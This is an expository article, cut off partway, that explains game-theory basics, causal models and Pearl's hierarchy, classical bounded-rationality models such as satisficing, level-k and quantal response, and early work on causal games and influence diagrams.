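# Bounded rationality and causal reasoning in game theory: causal normal form games and AI agents

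## Games, equilibria and causal models: the ideas needed

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what all of them do. The participants, or players, may be people, firms or computer programs. Classical game theory assumes that every player finds and takes the best available action. Real decision makers often fall short because they lack time, information or computing power, or act out of habit. Economists and psychologists call decision-making under such limits bounded rationality.

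In 2025, Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim at Columbia University approached the subject through causal theory. *Counterfactual Rationality* treats a player's impulse as the product of causes that the player cannot see, some of which may also affect the payoffs. The player may obey the impulse, ignore it, or use it as a clue. They call this model a causal normal form game. Later papers extended it to games with leaders and followers and to games of many moves, with results that seem to conflict. To follow these papers, a reader needs a little standard game theory and causal theory.

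### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Nash equilibrium

A normal-form game consists of a set of players, a list of actions for each player, and a rule that gives each player a numerical payoff for every combination of actions. The players choose once and at the same time. The mathematician John Nash (1951) assumed in *Non-Cooperative Games* that players do not collaborate or communicate with one another.

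The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police hold two suspects, and each can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by betraying him. Maiti and colleagues use the following payoffs, with player 1's number first in each cell. All are negative because they stand for punishments.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −7, −0.5 |
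| **Player 1 defects** | −0.5, −7 | −1.9, −1.9 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets −1 by cooperating and −0.5 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets −7 by cooperating and −1.9 by defecting. Player 1 does better by defecting in both cases, so defection dominates cooperation. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for player 2.

Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their actions. A player facing a mixed strategy compares expected payoffs. If player 2 cooperates with probability q, player 1 expects −7 + 6q from cooperating and −1.9 + 1.4q from defecting. The advantage of defecting is 5.1 − 4.6q, which is always at least 0.5, so player 1 does better by defecting whatever the value of q.

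A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This makes the outcome stable, but not necessarily good for the players. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players defect and get −1.9 each, although each would get −1 if both stayed silent.

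Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize over their actions. His proof maps each combination of strategies to the set of combinations that are best responses to it. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some combination belongs to its own set, which makes it an equilibrium. The proof does not depend on what the actions are, so one can add new kinds of action to a game and still apply the theorem, as long as the list of actions stays finite.

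### Sequence, private information and shared signals

An extensive-form game represents an interaction that unfolds in steps. It is a tree in which each branching point belongs to a player or to chance, and the payoffs are at the tips. If a player cannot tell two branching points apart, both are in the same information set, and the player must act the same way at each.

*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) uses a small game of deterrence. A defender either commits to retaliate or bluffs, and an adversary then attacks or holds back. An attack on a committed defender gives each side a payoff of −1,000. An attack on a bluffer gives the adversary 1 and the defender −1. If the adversary holds back, a committed defender gets 1 and the adversary gets −1, but if the defender is bluffing, both get 0.

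Backward induction solves such a game by starting from the last move. If the adversary can see the defender's choice, it will hold back against a commitment, because attacking would yield −1,000 and holding back yields −1. It will attack a bluff, because attacking yields 1 and holding back yields 0. The defender foresees this and commits, since committing then yields 1 and bluffing yields −1. The method also rules out empty threats. If the defender believed that the adversary would attack whatever the defender did, bluffing would be the better choice, and this pair of strategies, bluffing and always attacking, is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. But an adversary facing a committed defender would not carry out the threat. A subgame perfect equilibrium is one that remains an equilibrium in every self-contained part of the tree, which this one does not.

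In Stackelberg play, one player, the leader, commits first. The follower observes the commitment and best-responds, and the leader chooses with that response in mind. The solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The defender above benefits from leading, because if both sides moved at once there would also be an equilibrium in which the defender bluffs and the adversary attacks. Leading does not always help. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the leader knows that the follower will defect against either action, so the choice is between −7 for cooperating and −1.9 for defecting.

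A Bayesian game adds private information. Each player has a type that only that player knows, and all players share a common prior, the probability distribution from which types are drawn. In one variant of the deterrence game, Vonk and colleagues give the adversary protection against retaliation with probability 3/4. Both players know this probability, but only the adversary knows whether it has the protection.

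In a correlated equilibrium, players base their actions on signals from a shared source, such as a coin that both can see, and no player gains by deviating from the plan if the others follow it. For example, a couple want to spend the evening together. Going to the ballet is worth 2 to the first and 1 to the second, going to football is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second, and spending the evening apart is worth nothing to either. If they let a fair coin decide, each gets 1.5 on average, whereas always choosing the same event would give one of them 2 and the other 1. A coin doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the coin shows.

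### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a description of how a set of quantities come about. It has four parts:

- hidden variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- observed variables;
- an equation for each observed variable, which produces its value from other variables, hidden or observed;
- a probability distribution over the hidden variables.

Once the hidden variables have their values, the equations settle everything else, so all the randomness in the model enters through the hidden part.

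An imaginary casino makes a good example. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, published it in 2015. The casino has two slot machines, and an observer sees two variables: X, the machine a gambler plays (0 or 1), and Y, whether the gambler wins (1) or loses (0). Behind them are two hidden variables, D for whether the gambler is drunk and B for whether a machine is blinking, each as likely as not and independent of the other. Left to themselves, gamblers play machine 1 if exactly one of D and B is true, and machine 0 otherwise. They do not know this about themselves. The casino does, and it has fitted the machines with sensors that adjust the odds:

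| Drunk (D) | Blinking (B) | Machine the gambler is drawn to | Chance of winning on machine 0 | Chance of winning on machine 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In every row, the gambler is inclined to choose the worse machine. We can turn the chances into an equation for Y by adding one more hidden variable, a luck number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The gambler wins if this number is below the chance of winning in the table.

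D and B together form an unobserved confounder, a hidden common cause that influences both what the gambler is inclined to do and what the gambler receives. In a medical example that Bareinboim and his co-authors mention, doctors prescribe an expensive drug mostly to wealthy patients, who eat better and would have recovered anyway, so the drug looks more effective than it is.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

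The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished three levels of question that one can study with such a model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) calls them the Pearl Causal Hierarchy and matches them to seeing, doing and imagining.

Seeing means watching the system run. The people at machine 0 come in equal numbers from the first and last rows of the table, where their chances of winning are 0.10 and 0.20, so they win 15% of the time. The people at machine 1 come from the middle rows and also win 15% of the time. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.15.

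Doing means setting a variable from outside. The do-operation, written do(X = 0), deletes the equation that normally produces X and puts the constant 0 in its place, while the other equations and the distribution of the hidden variables stay as they were. Everybody now plays machine 0, drunk or sober, so all four rows count equally:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30.

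Machine 1 gives the same figure. Government inspectors who assign people to machines by coin toss are carrying out a do-operation, and they find a payout of 30%, the legal minimum in the story. Ordinary customers get half that. The whole gap comes from the hidden common cause. If D and B affected the odds but not where people sat, observing customers and assigning them at random would give the same payout.

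An action can even be associated with better outcomes when imposing it on everyone would make outcomes worse. In a medical example from the 2020 chapter, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet 25% would survive if the health service gave the drug to everyone, and 40% would survive if it gave the drug to no one. Doctors prescribe the drug for a symptom that appears only in patients with a natural resistance to the disease, and these patients survive mostly because of that resistance.

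Imagining, the counterfactual level, combines the two operations. One first uses what has been seen to learn about the hidden variables, then changes the action while leaving those variables alone. For example, a gambler about to play machine 0 might ask how likely a win would be on machine 1 instead. The inclination towards machine 0 places the gambler in the first or the last row, where the chance of winning on machine 1 is 0.50 or 0.40 respectively. The average is 0.45, written P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0) = 0.45, where Y₁ is the result if X were 1. A gambler drawn to machine 1 would likewise win 45% of the time on machine 0.

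So a gambler who always does the opposite of what he feels like doing wins three times as often as one who follows his inclination, and 1.5 times as often as one who flips a coin. He can do this without learning whether he is drunk or whether the lights matter, because his inclination depends on the same hidden facts as the odds do.

Experiments can answer some counterfactual questions but not others. In the casino paper, Bareinboim and colleagues describe how to measure the 0.45 by stopping people just before they pull the lever, recording which machine they were about to play, and then choosing a machine for them at random. It is harder to find the probability that somebody who has already played machine 0 and lost would have won on machine 1. That probability is about 0.35 if a single luck number governs both machines, and about 0.45 if each machine has its own. The two versions of the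 model agree on every other figure given above, and no experiment can tell them apart, because nobody can replay the lost game. Bareinboim and colleagues prove in the 2020 chapter that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level of the hierarchy leave questions at the levels above it undecided, so observation doesn't settle what would happen under intervention and experiments don't settle every counterfactual.

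### What a payoff table contains

The Prisoner's Dilemma table can now be read in causal terms. The −7 in the upper right cell is player 1's expected payoff when player 1 is set to cooperate and player 2 is set to defect, written do(X₁ = cooperate) and do(X₂ = defect). The other cells can be read the same way. Maiti and colleagues show that any normal-form game can be rewritten as a causal game in which players may only set their actions deliberately, and that any causal game with that restriction can be rewritten as a normal-form game. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) observe in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* that models of games usually leave the causal concepts implicit.

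Leaving them implicit does no harm as long as no hidden factor affects both a player's inclinations and the payoffs. If one does, the table is incomplete, as the inspectors' 30% was. Maiti and colleagues describe two prisoners for whom an onlooker, watching them act on impulse, would record a payoff of 0 each whenever both defect. An experimenter who assigned the same two actions at random would record −1.9 each, as in the table above. Both records are correct, but only the experimenter's appears in the classical game, because its players have no instincts. They can only set an action (L2, in the notation of Maiti and colleagues), not follow an instinct (L1) or use one as evidence (L3). What does an analysis of the classical table miss if real players have instincts that share hidden causes with the payoffs?

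## From 1955: limited rationality inside classical game theory

Economists began to relax the assumption of perfect rationality decades before anyone put causal models into games. They mostly kept the payoff table and changed how a player chooses from it. Each of their models captures a real limit on decision-making, and some fit human behaviour much better than Nash equilibrium does.

### Settling for good enough

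Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) criticizes the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his options, can put a value on every outcome and can compute which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people carry out such computations in choices of any complexity. He suggested that they often sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones instead, and he called the boundary the aspiration level. For example, somebody selling a house might decide that any offer of at least $15,000 is acceptable. Such a cut-off makes sense if the seller has to answer each offer before seeing the next, because the seller then can't compare all the offers and pick the best.

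In Simon's procedure, the player first looks for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, then for an action that can only lead to outcomes in that set. Economists now call this satisficing. It can save a great deal of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. In two positions he tried, searching for clearly winning lines left fewer than 100 variations to examine. The phrase "bounded rationality" came two years later in his book *Models of Man*, as Competition Policy International notes in its introduction to a reprint of the paper.

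Suppose a suspect in the Prisoner's Dilemma regards −2 or better as satisfactory. Cooperating could lead to −7, so it is not a satisfactory choice. Defecting leads to −0.5 or −1.9, so the suspect can choose it without predicting what the other will do. If the suspect wants at least −1, neither action guarantees it, and the procedure selects neither. Simon acknowledged that a satisfactory action may not exist and may not be unique. Thumm (2025) later used satisficing in an example of a leader-follower game.

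Epsilon-equilibrium applies a similar tolerance to all the players. It is a combination of strategies in which no player could gain more than a small amount, ε, by changing strategy alone. With ε = 0, this is a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose opponent cooperates would gain 0.5 by defecting instead of cooperating, so mutual cooperation is an epsilon-equilibrium if ε is 0.5 or more. Mutual defection is an epsilon-equilibrium for every ε, so the concept allows cooperation without predicting it. A tolerance of 0.5 is also large in a game where mutual cooperation is only 0.9 better for each player than mutual defection.

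A much smaller tolerance is enough if the same two players meet many times. Suppose they play 100 rounds, care about their average payoff, and both follow grim trigger, a rule under which a player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. The best way to exploit this rule is to defect only in the last round, when no punishment can follow. That gains 0.5 once, or 0.005 per round.

### Limited memory

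If ε is exactly zero, that last-round gain is enough to prevent cooperation. Both players will defect in round 100. Since nothing they do in round 99 can change this, they will defect in round 99 too, and by backward induction in every earlier round.

A limit on memory can block this argument. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) traces the idea to Abraham Neyman, who in 1985 modelled the players of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes an action, and a rule determines the next state based on the current state and the other player's last move. Grim trigger needs only two states, one that cooperates and one that defects.

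To exploit grim trigger in round 100, a machine must count the rounds. Its opponent cooperates in every round before that, so the machine can count only by moving to a new state each time, which takes 100 states. A machine with 99 states can defect for the first time in round 99 at the latest, if it defects at all. It then gains 0.5 in round 99 but gets −1.9 instead of −1 in round 100, so it ends up 0.4 worse off. If both players have at least two states and fewer than 100, neither can gain by abandoning grim trigger, so cooperation throughout is a Nash equilibrium. Each player gets −100 in total, compared with −190 if both always defect.

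Ariel Rubinstein (1986) assumed that a player's payoff falls with the number of states in its machine. This penalty can have the opposite effect from a limit on machine size. When two grim-trigger machines meet, neither ever uses its punishing state. However small the penalty, a player does better by dropping that state and using a machine that always cooperates. The other player can then defect without being punished. So this pair of machines is no longer an equilibrium, although other pairs may still support cooperation.

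### Limited depth, and the Traveler's Dilemma

A Nash equilibrium requires each player's expectations about the others to be correct. Level-k models drop this requirement. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the others and picks an action at random or takes an obvious one. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), a player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, not just the one directly below.

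These models add little to the analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defection dominates, so every player from level 1 upwards defects. The models matter more in games where the best action depends on a long chain of reasoning about the other player.

The economist Kaushik Basu devised such a game in 1994. In the version told in Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*, an airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two travellers, Lucy and Pete. The airline manager does not know what the antiques are worth, so he asks each traveller to write down a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100, without conferring. If the numbers match, he pays each traveller that amount. Otherwise he treats the lower number as the true price, and pays $2 more than that to the traveller who wrote it and $2 less than that to the other.

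If both claim 100, both receive 100. But if Pete claims 100, Lucy can claim 99 and receive 101. Pete should then claim 98, which would bring him 100 instead of the 97 he would get by staying at 100. The best reply to any claim above 2 is to claim one dollar less. The process stops at 2, because a traveller who claims more than 2 when the other claims 2 receives nothing. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2.

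Level-k players do not reason all the way down to 2. If a level-0 player claims the maximum, level 1 claims 99, level 2 claims 98 and level 3 claims 97. A player would need 98 steps of reasoning to reach 2. Two level-3 players receive 97 each, far more than two perfectly rational players would get. The result is similar if level 0 is equally likely to make any claim. Level 1's expected payoff is then highest at 96 and 97, so it claims one of those two numbers.

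Goeree and Holt tested a version of this game in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001). Fifty subjects made claims between 180 and 300 cents. Each played once with a bonus and penalty of 180 cents and once with 5 cents, with other games in between. The equilibrium claim is 180 in both cases. With the large penalty, close to 80% of the subjects chose 180, and the average claim was 201. With the small penalty, about the same proportion made claims at or near the top of the range, and the average was 280.

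Confusion about the rules is probably not the main reason. Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005), in *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, asked members of the Game Theory Society to play the game once and say what they expected their opponents to do. Very few played the equilibrium or expected others to. A fifth made the cooperative claim, even though another strategy does better whatever the opponent does.

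Level-k reasoning explains the effect of the penalty only under some assumptions about level 0. If level 0 claims 300, level 1 claims 299 with either penalty, and the model predicts hardly any difference. If level 0 claims at random, level 1's best claim is 290 or 291 with the 5-cent penalty and 180 with the 180-cent penalty, which is close to the observed claims. Researchers can't observe level 0 directly, so they have some freedom to pick the assumption that fits the data.

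### Limited precision

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, modelled players who make mistakes, but make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the most common version, the logit version, a player with a set of actions chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)).

Here u(a) is the expected payoff of action a, given how the other players behave, and the sum runs over all the player's actions b. The number λ is the player's precision. If λ is 0, the player ignores payoffs and picks each action with equal probability. As λ grows, the player gets closer to a best response.

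The other players' behaviour depends on the same formula, so the probabilities have to be consistent with one another. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of probabilities that the formula returns when every player expects the others to use them. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always exists, and that the logit version approaches Nash equilibria as the error goes to zero.

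In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the advantage of defecting is 5.1 − 4.6q if the other player cooperates with probability q. If both players have the same precision and cooperate equally often, the equilibrium condition is

q = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(5.1 − 4.6q))).

One can solve this by guessing q, putting the guess into the right-hand side and repeating with the result. With λ = 0.2 and a first guess of 0.5, the successive values are about 0.364, 0.335, 0.329 and 0.328, where they settle, so each player cooperates about 33% of the time. With λ = 1, the solution is about 0.006, so the players almost never cooperate.

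This extra cooperation makes the players worse off. At λ = 0.2, the average payoff is about −2.62, compared with −1.9 each if both defect. The players make their mistakes independently, so a player who cooperates usually meets a defector and gets −7. Both cooperate, and get −1 each, only about 11% of the time.

Quantal response can explain why the penalty matters in the Traveler's Dilemma. Suppose that a subject in Goeree and Holt's experiment claims 300 cents when the other claims 180. The subject gets 175 cents instead of 180 with the small penalty, but nothing with the large one, so overclaiming is a much more expensive mistake when the penalty is large. If people expect others to overclaim, a high claim is no longer much of a mistake, which pushes claims up further. In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca varied the two players' bonuses and penalties separately.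 When both players' amounts changed together, the whole effect on a player's claim came from the change in that player's own bonus and penalty.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, list many other games in which the model matches behaviour that Nash equilibrium cannot, and researchers now also fit it to the choices of language models. But Haile and colleagues also show that a good fit may mean very little. One can derive quantal response by adding a random shock to each action's payoff and having the player choose the action that then looks best. They prove that, for any finite game played once and any behaviour that gives every action some chance of occurring, there are shocks that make the model fit perfectly. This holds even if the shocks to a player's actions must be independent, or if they must all have the same distribution.

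The logit version requires both, so data can contradict it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, it predicts a cooperation rate of at most 50%, since defecting always has the higher payoff. Haile and colleagues also mention an experiment in which the logit model did not fit the data when both players were assigned the same λ. The experimenters then proposed a separate λ for each player, and every such addition makes the model harder to refute.

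### Costly computation

A player might also know how to find the best action but decide that it isn't worth the effort. Halpern and Pass illustrate this with a one-player game. The player sees a large odd number and can either take $1 or say whether the number is prime, winning $2 if right and losing $1,000 if wrong. In classical theory the player always computes the answer, however long the number is. A sensible person takes the $1 once the effort of computing the answer outweighs the extra dollar.

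In Halpern and Pass's general model, each player chooses a program, formally a Turing machine, which determines the player's action. Payoffs depend on everyone's actions and on the complexity of the programs, which can represent running time, memory or length. Halpern and Pass report that suitable complexity penalties can explain why people cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round. The model also gives a reason for epsilon-equilibrium, because if changing strategy itself reduces a player's payoff by slightly more than ε, nobody will do it for a gain of ε or less.

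Costs of this kind can leave a game with no Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A program that always makes the same move costs 1, and a program that randomises costs 2. Without these costs, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. If player 2 does this, player 1 expects 0 before costs from any way of playing. Player 1 will therefore stop randomising, since it yields −2 after costs, while always playing rock yields −1.

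The same reasoning applies against any opponent, because some fixed move does at least as well as a mixture and carries a smaller penalty. So neither player randomises in equilibrium. But two fixed moves cannot form an equilibrium either, since the loser would switch to a winning move, and after a tie either player would. Nash's existence theorem does not cover this game, because it assumes that players can randomise without penalty. Halpern and Pass show that an equilibrium does exist if randomising carries no penalty. Their *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) states the further technical condition that a machine can compute the relevant probabilities.

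In this model, testing a large number for primality lowers a player's utility. Oddly, though, players are assumed to know how much every program would lower it and which program is best, without losing any utility to find out. Halpern and Pass defend this assumption for players with enough experience of the programs. It is less plausible for someone facing a new problem, which is the situation Simon had in mind.

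### Leaders who exploit a follower's bias

In a Stackelberg game, the follower's limits are an opportunity for the leader. Karwowski, Mańdziuk and Żychowski (2022), in *Sequential Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, study followers with an anchoring bias, a tendency to see probabilities as more equal than they are. If the leader takes one of n actions with probability p, the follower perceives

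p′ = (1 − α)p + α/n,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the bias.

A small example shows what the leader can gain. The leader is a guard who protects two buildings, A with goods worth 3 and B with goods worth 1, but can be at only one of them at a time. A thief knows how often the guard is at each building and picks one to rob. If the guard is there, the thief gets nothing. Otherwise, the thief takes the goods and the guard loses their value. Against a rational thief, the guard should spend 75% of the time at A. Either building is then worth 0.75 to the thief on average, and no other split is better for the guard.

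A thief with a bias of α = 0.5 perceives the 75% as 62.5%, so A seems to be worth 3 × 0.375 = 1.125 and B only 0.625. The thief goes to A, and the guard still loses 0.75 on average. But a guard who knows about the bias can do better by staying at A 99% of the time. The thief perceives this as 74.5%, so A still seems slightly better than B, at 0.765 against 0.745. The thief goes to A again and almost always meets the guard, whose average loss falls to 0.03.

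Karwowski and colleagues apply the bias separately at each step of a longer game, so the distortions multiply. If a patrol makes three moves in a row, each chosen with probability 0.8 from two options, the true probability of the sequence is 0.51 but the follower perceives it as 0.27. In simulations with α = 0.5, a leader who ignored the bias did worse than four of the five methods that allow for it, and beat only an approximate one that also performs poorly against rational opponents. This is expected, because the simulated followers had exactly the bias that the methods assumed.

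A harder test used human followers. Students of mathematics and computer science in Warsaw played intruders in a warehouse, moving from room to room for five steps while a computer, as leader, patrolled. Before each game, they could study the patrol's probabilities for up to 15 minutes. The computer used either the ordinary Stackelberg strategy or one of two versions adjusted for anchoring, and the students were not told which. Karwowski and colleagues analysed 1,056 plays of 16 games, in which the leader's payoff could range from −1 to 0.2. The leader averaged −0.137 with the ordinary strategy, and −0.106 and −0.110 with the adjusted ones.

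The difference is in the expected direction but not statistically significant. For the better of the adjusted strategies, p was 0.187, so chance alone would produce an advantage at least this large about 19% of the time. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that people have this bias or that a leader can profit from it.

Leaders can also exploit imprecise followers. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025), the follower obeys the quantal response formula, and a leader who knows the follower's payoffs and λ chooses the best strategy against that follower. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) points out that a follower's mistakes can even help a leader who does not know the payoffs. A player who always defects reveals only that defecting is better. If a player with a known λ of 0.2 cooperates 33% of the time, an observer can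 use the formula to calculate that the payoff from defecting is about 3.6 higher.

### What each model limits

Each of these models weakens one part of the classical player and leaves other demanding assumptions in place.

| Model | What it limits | What the player can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Search for better options | Recognise an action that guarantees a satisfactory outcome |
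| Epsilon-equilibrium | Pursuit of small gains | Find a strategy within ε of the best |
| Finite automata | Memory | Choose the best machine of the permitted size |
| Level-k and cognitive hierarchy | Depth of reasoning about others | Best-respond to the expected opponents |
| Quantal response | Precision | Predict how often the others take each action |
| Costly computation | Computation | Know the cost and performance of every program |
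| Anchoring | Perception of probabilities | Best-respond to the perceived probabilities |

In the models' standard forms, a player who is about to make an error cannot learn anything from it about hidden circumstances that affect the payoffs. An observer can still learn from the frequency of errors how much the player cares about an outcome, as in the example with λ = 0.2. One reading of quantal response is a partial exception. Haile and colleagues note that the random shocks may be real influences on the player's payoff that the table leaves out. The player's choice then depends on something that matters, but the player has already made the best use of it, so the apparent error is not an error.

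In the casino example, the two machines pay out equally often under random assignment, so both actions are equally good for a quantal response player. Whatever the value of λ, this player picks each machine half the time, regardless of drink and blinking lights, and wins 30% of the time. Tuning λ, adding memory or deepening the player's reasoning would not produce the 15% win rate of gamblers who follow their inclination or the 45% win rate of those who do the opposite, because the player's choice would still be unrelated to the hidden facts that set the odds. To produce those win rates, a model has to include the causes of the gambler's inclination.

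## 2003 to 2024: causal models enter decisions and games

Before 2025, two lines of research brought causal models into the study of decisions and games. In the first, researchers drew games as causal diagrams to predict the effects of intervening in them. These diagrams can include many players but don't represent the players' instincts. The second line began with a casino problem that models the instinct of a single player.

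### Games as diagrams

Hammond and colleagues use a hiring game that goes back to the economist Michael Spence. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system observes whether the worker has a degree, but not the worker's temperament, and offers a job or rejects the worker. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff. Going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. It neither gains nor loses by rejecting a lazy worker.

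As a tree, this game has seven branching points and eight endings. In 2003, Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced a more compact picture, the multi-agent influence diagram. It needs only five nodes here, for the worker's temperament, the two decisions and the two payoffs. An arrow into a payoff shows what the payoff depends on, and an arrow into a decision shows what the player knows when making it. Arrows run from temperament to the university decision and from the university decision to the hiring decision. None runs from temperament to the hiring decision, because the system cannot observe temperament. The difference in size is larger in bigger games, since another yes-or-no event can double the number of endings in a tree but adds only one node to the diagram.

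A decision node has no probabilities until its player supplies a decision rule, which gives the probability of each action for each thing the player might observe. The worker's rule consists of two numbers, the probability of going to university if hard-working and the probability if lazy. The system's rule also has two, the probability of hiring a graduate and the probability of hiring somebody without a degree. Once both rules are set, one can calculate the probability of every outcome.

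If an applicant is hard-working with probability m, the firm expects 3m − 2(1 − m) from hiring and −m from rejecting, so it should hire whenever m is at least 1/3. Hammond and colleagues list three kinds of equilibrium:

| Equilibrium | Worker | Hiring system | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No degrees | Never goes to university | Hires people without a degree, and may treat graduates in any way | 5 |
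| Some degrees | Goes half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | Hires all graduates and 80% of the others | 4 |
| All degrees | Always goes | Hires all graduates and at most 60% of the others | 3.5 |

In the middle row, a hard worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 with a degree and 0.8 × 5 = 4 without one, so either choice is a best response. A lazy worker would get only 3 with a degree and so doesn't get one. Exactly one in three people without a degree is then hard-working, so the firm does equally well by hiring or rejecting them, and the system can do either.

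These diagrams already cover games with several moves, since a player can have many decision nodes and later decisions can depend on earlier ones. Hammond and colleagues give procedures for turning any such diagram into a game tree and any tree into a diagram, and prove that the Nash equilibria correspond. They also prove that an equilibrium exists in which players randomise separately at each decision, if no player forgets past moves or information. A somewhat weaker condition is enough, but without any such condition, such an equilibrium may not exist.

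A diagram can also show separately solvable parts of a game that the tree hides. Hammond and colleagues change the hiring game so that the firm cares about the worker's degree but not about temperament. Suppose the firm now gets 3 for hiring a graduate, −2 for hiring anyone else and 0 for rejecting. In one Nash equilibrium, the system rejects everyone and the worker skips university. The firm loses nothing by rejecting graduates, because there are none. But if a graduate did apply, the firm would want to hire them, so the threat to reject graduates is empty.

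Subgame perfection normally rules out empty threats. It does not do so in this game's tree, because the system cannot tell hard-working graduates from lazy ones, and a subgame, which is a self-contained part of the tree, cannot split an information set. In the diagram, however, the hiring decision forms its own subgame because no arrow runs from temperament to the firm's payoff. In that subgame the system has to hire graduates, so the worker does best by getting a degree.

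### Players who are unsure of the causes

In the hiring game, both players know how the game works. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who do not. They start with a single player, who knows that actions cause outcomes but not which causal model is the true one. This player has a probability P(g) for each candidate model g, and values an action a at

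Σ P(g) Σ P_g(c | do(a)) u(c),

where the first sum runs over the models and the second over the outcomes c. P_g(c | do(a)) is the probability, according to model g, that setting the action to a produces the outcome c, and u(c) is the value of that outcome. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues call this a causal decision problem. They argue that a player whose preferences meet the statistician Leonard Savage's standards of rationality must choose as if by this formula, for some set of beliefs about the models.

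Suppose, for example, that a prisoner in the Prisoner's Dilemma considers two causal models equally likely. In the first, testimony affects sentences as in the earlier payoff table. In the second, the court ignores testimony and each prisoner gets −1, but a prisoner who betrays the other suffers revenge that adds another −2. If the other prisoner cooperates, cooperating yields −1 in both models. Defecting yields −0.5 in the first and −3 in the second, which averages −1.75, so cooperating is better. If the other defects, cooperating averages −4 and defecting averages −2.45, so defecting is better.

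When both prisoners hold these beliefs, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. If they become more than 80% sure of the first model, only mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues use the term "causal Nash equilibrium" for an equilibrium in which each player's action is best given the others' actions and the player's own beliefs about the causes. Maiti and colleagues used the same name for a different concept in 2025. In the 2019 version, players choose among ordinary interventional actions and never consult an instinct.

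The mathematics of the 2019 paper is less complete for games than for single players. Its printed formula for games multiplies the probability of one causal model by the probability of an outcome under that model, but omits the sum over models that appears in the single-player theorem. Without that sum, the results don't add up to 1, as probabilities must. The existence result requires each player to choose from a continuous range of actions and to have preferences that meet certain smoothness and shape conditions, so it doesn't apply directly to a choice between two separate actions such as cooperating and defecting. Hammond and colleagues regard the paper's game as essentially a Bayesian game in which an unknown causal model determines the outcomes.

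### Interventions that players know about

Some arrows in an influence diagram may represent correlations rather than causes, and then the diagram cannot predict what happens when somebody changes part of the game. Hammond and colleagues define a causal game as an influence diagram that correctly predicts the effects of every intervention, whichever decision rules the players use. A structural causal game adds hidden variables and exact equations, as in a structural causal model, so that one can also answer counterfactual questions.

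Players who hear of interference in a game may change their behaviour, unlike a machine or a chemical reaction. To represent this, Hammond and colleagues add a mechanism variable for every node in the diagram, which represents how the node gets its value. The mechanism variable for the worker's temperament is the probability of being hard-working, and the one for a decision is the player's decision rule. Arrows between mechanism variables show what a player takes into account when choosing a rule. The worker's best rule depends on the system's rule and vice versa, so an arrow runs in each direction between the two.

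There are two ways to intervene on a decision. What Hammond and colleagues call a post-policy intervention changes the decision itself after the players have settled their rules. A pre-policy intervention changes the mechanism variable first and lets the other players respond.

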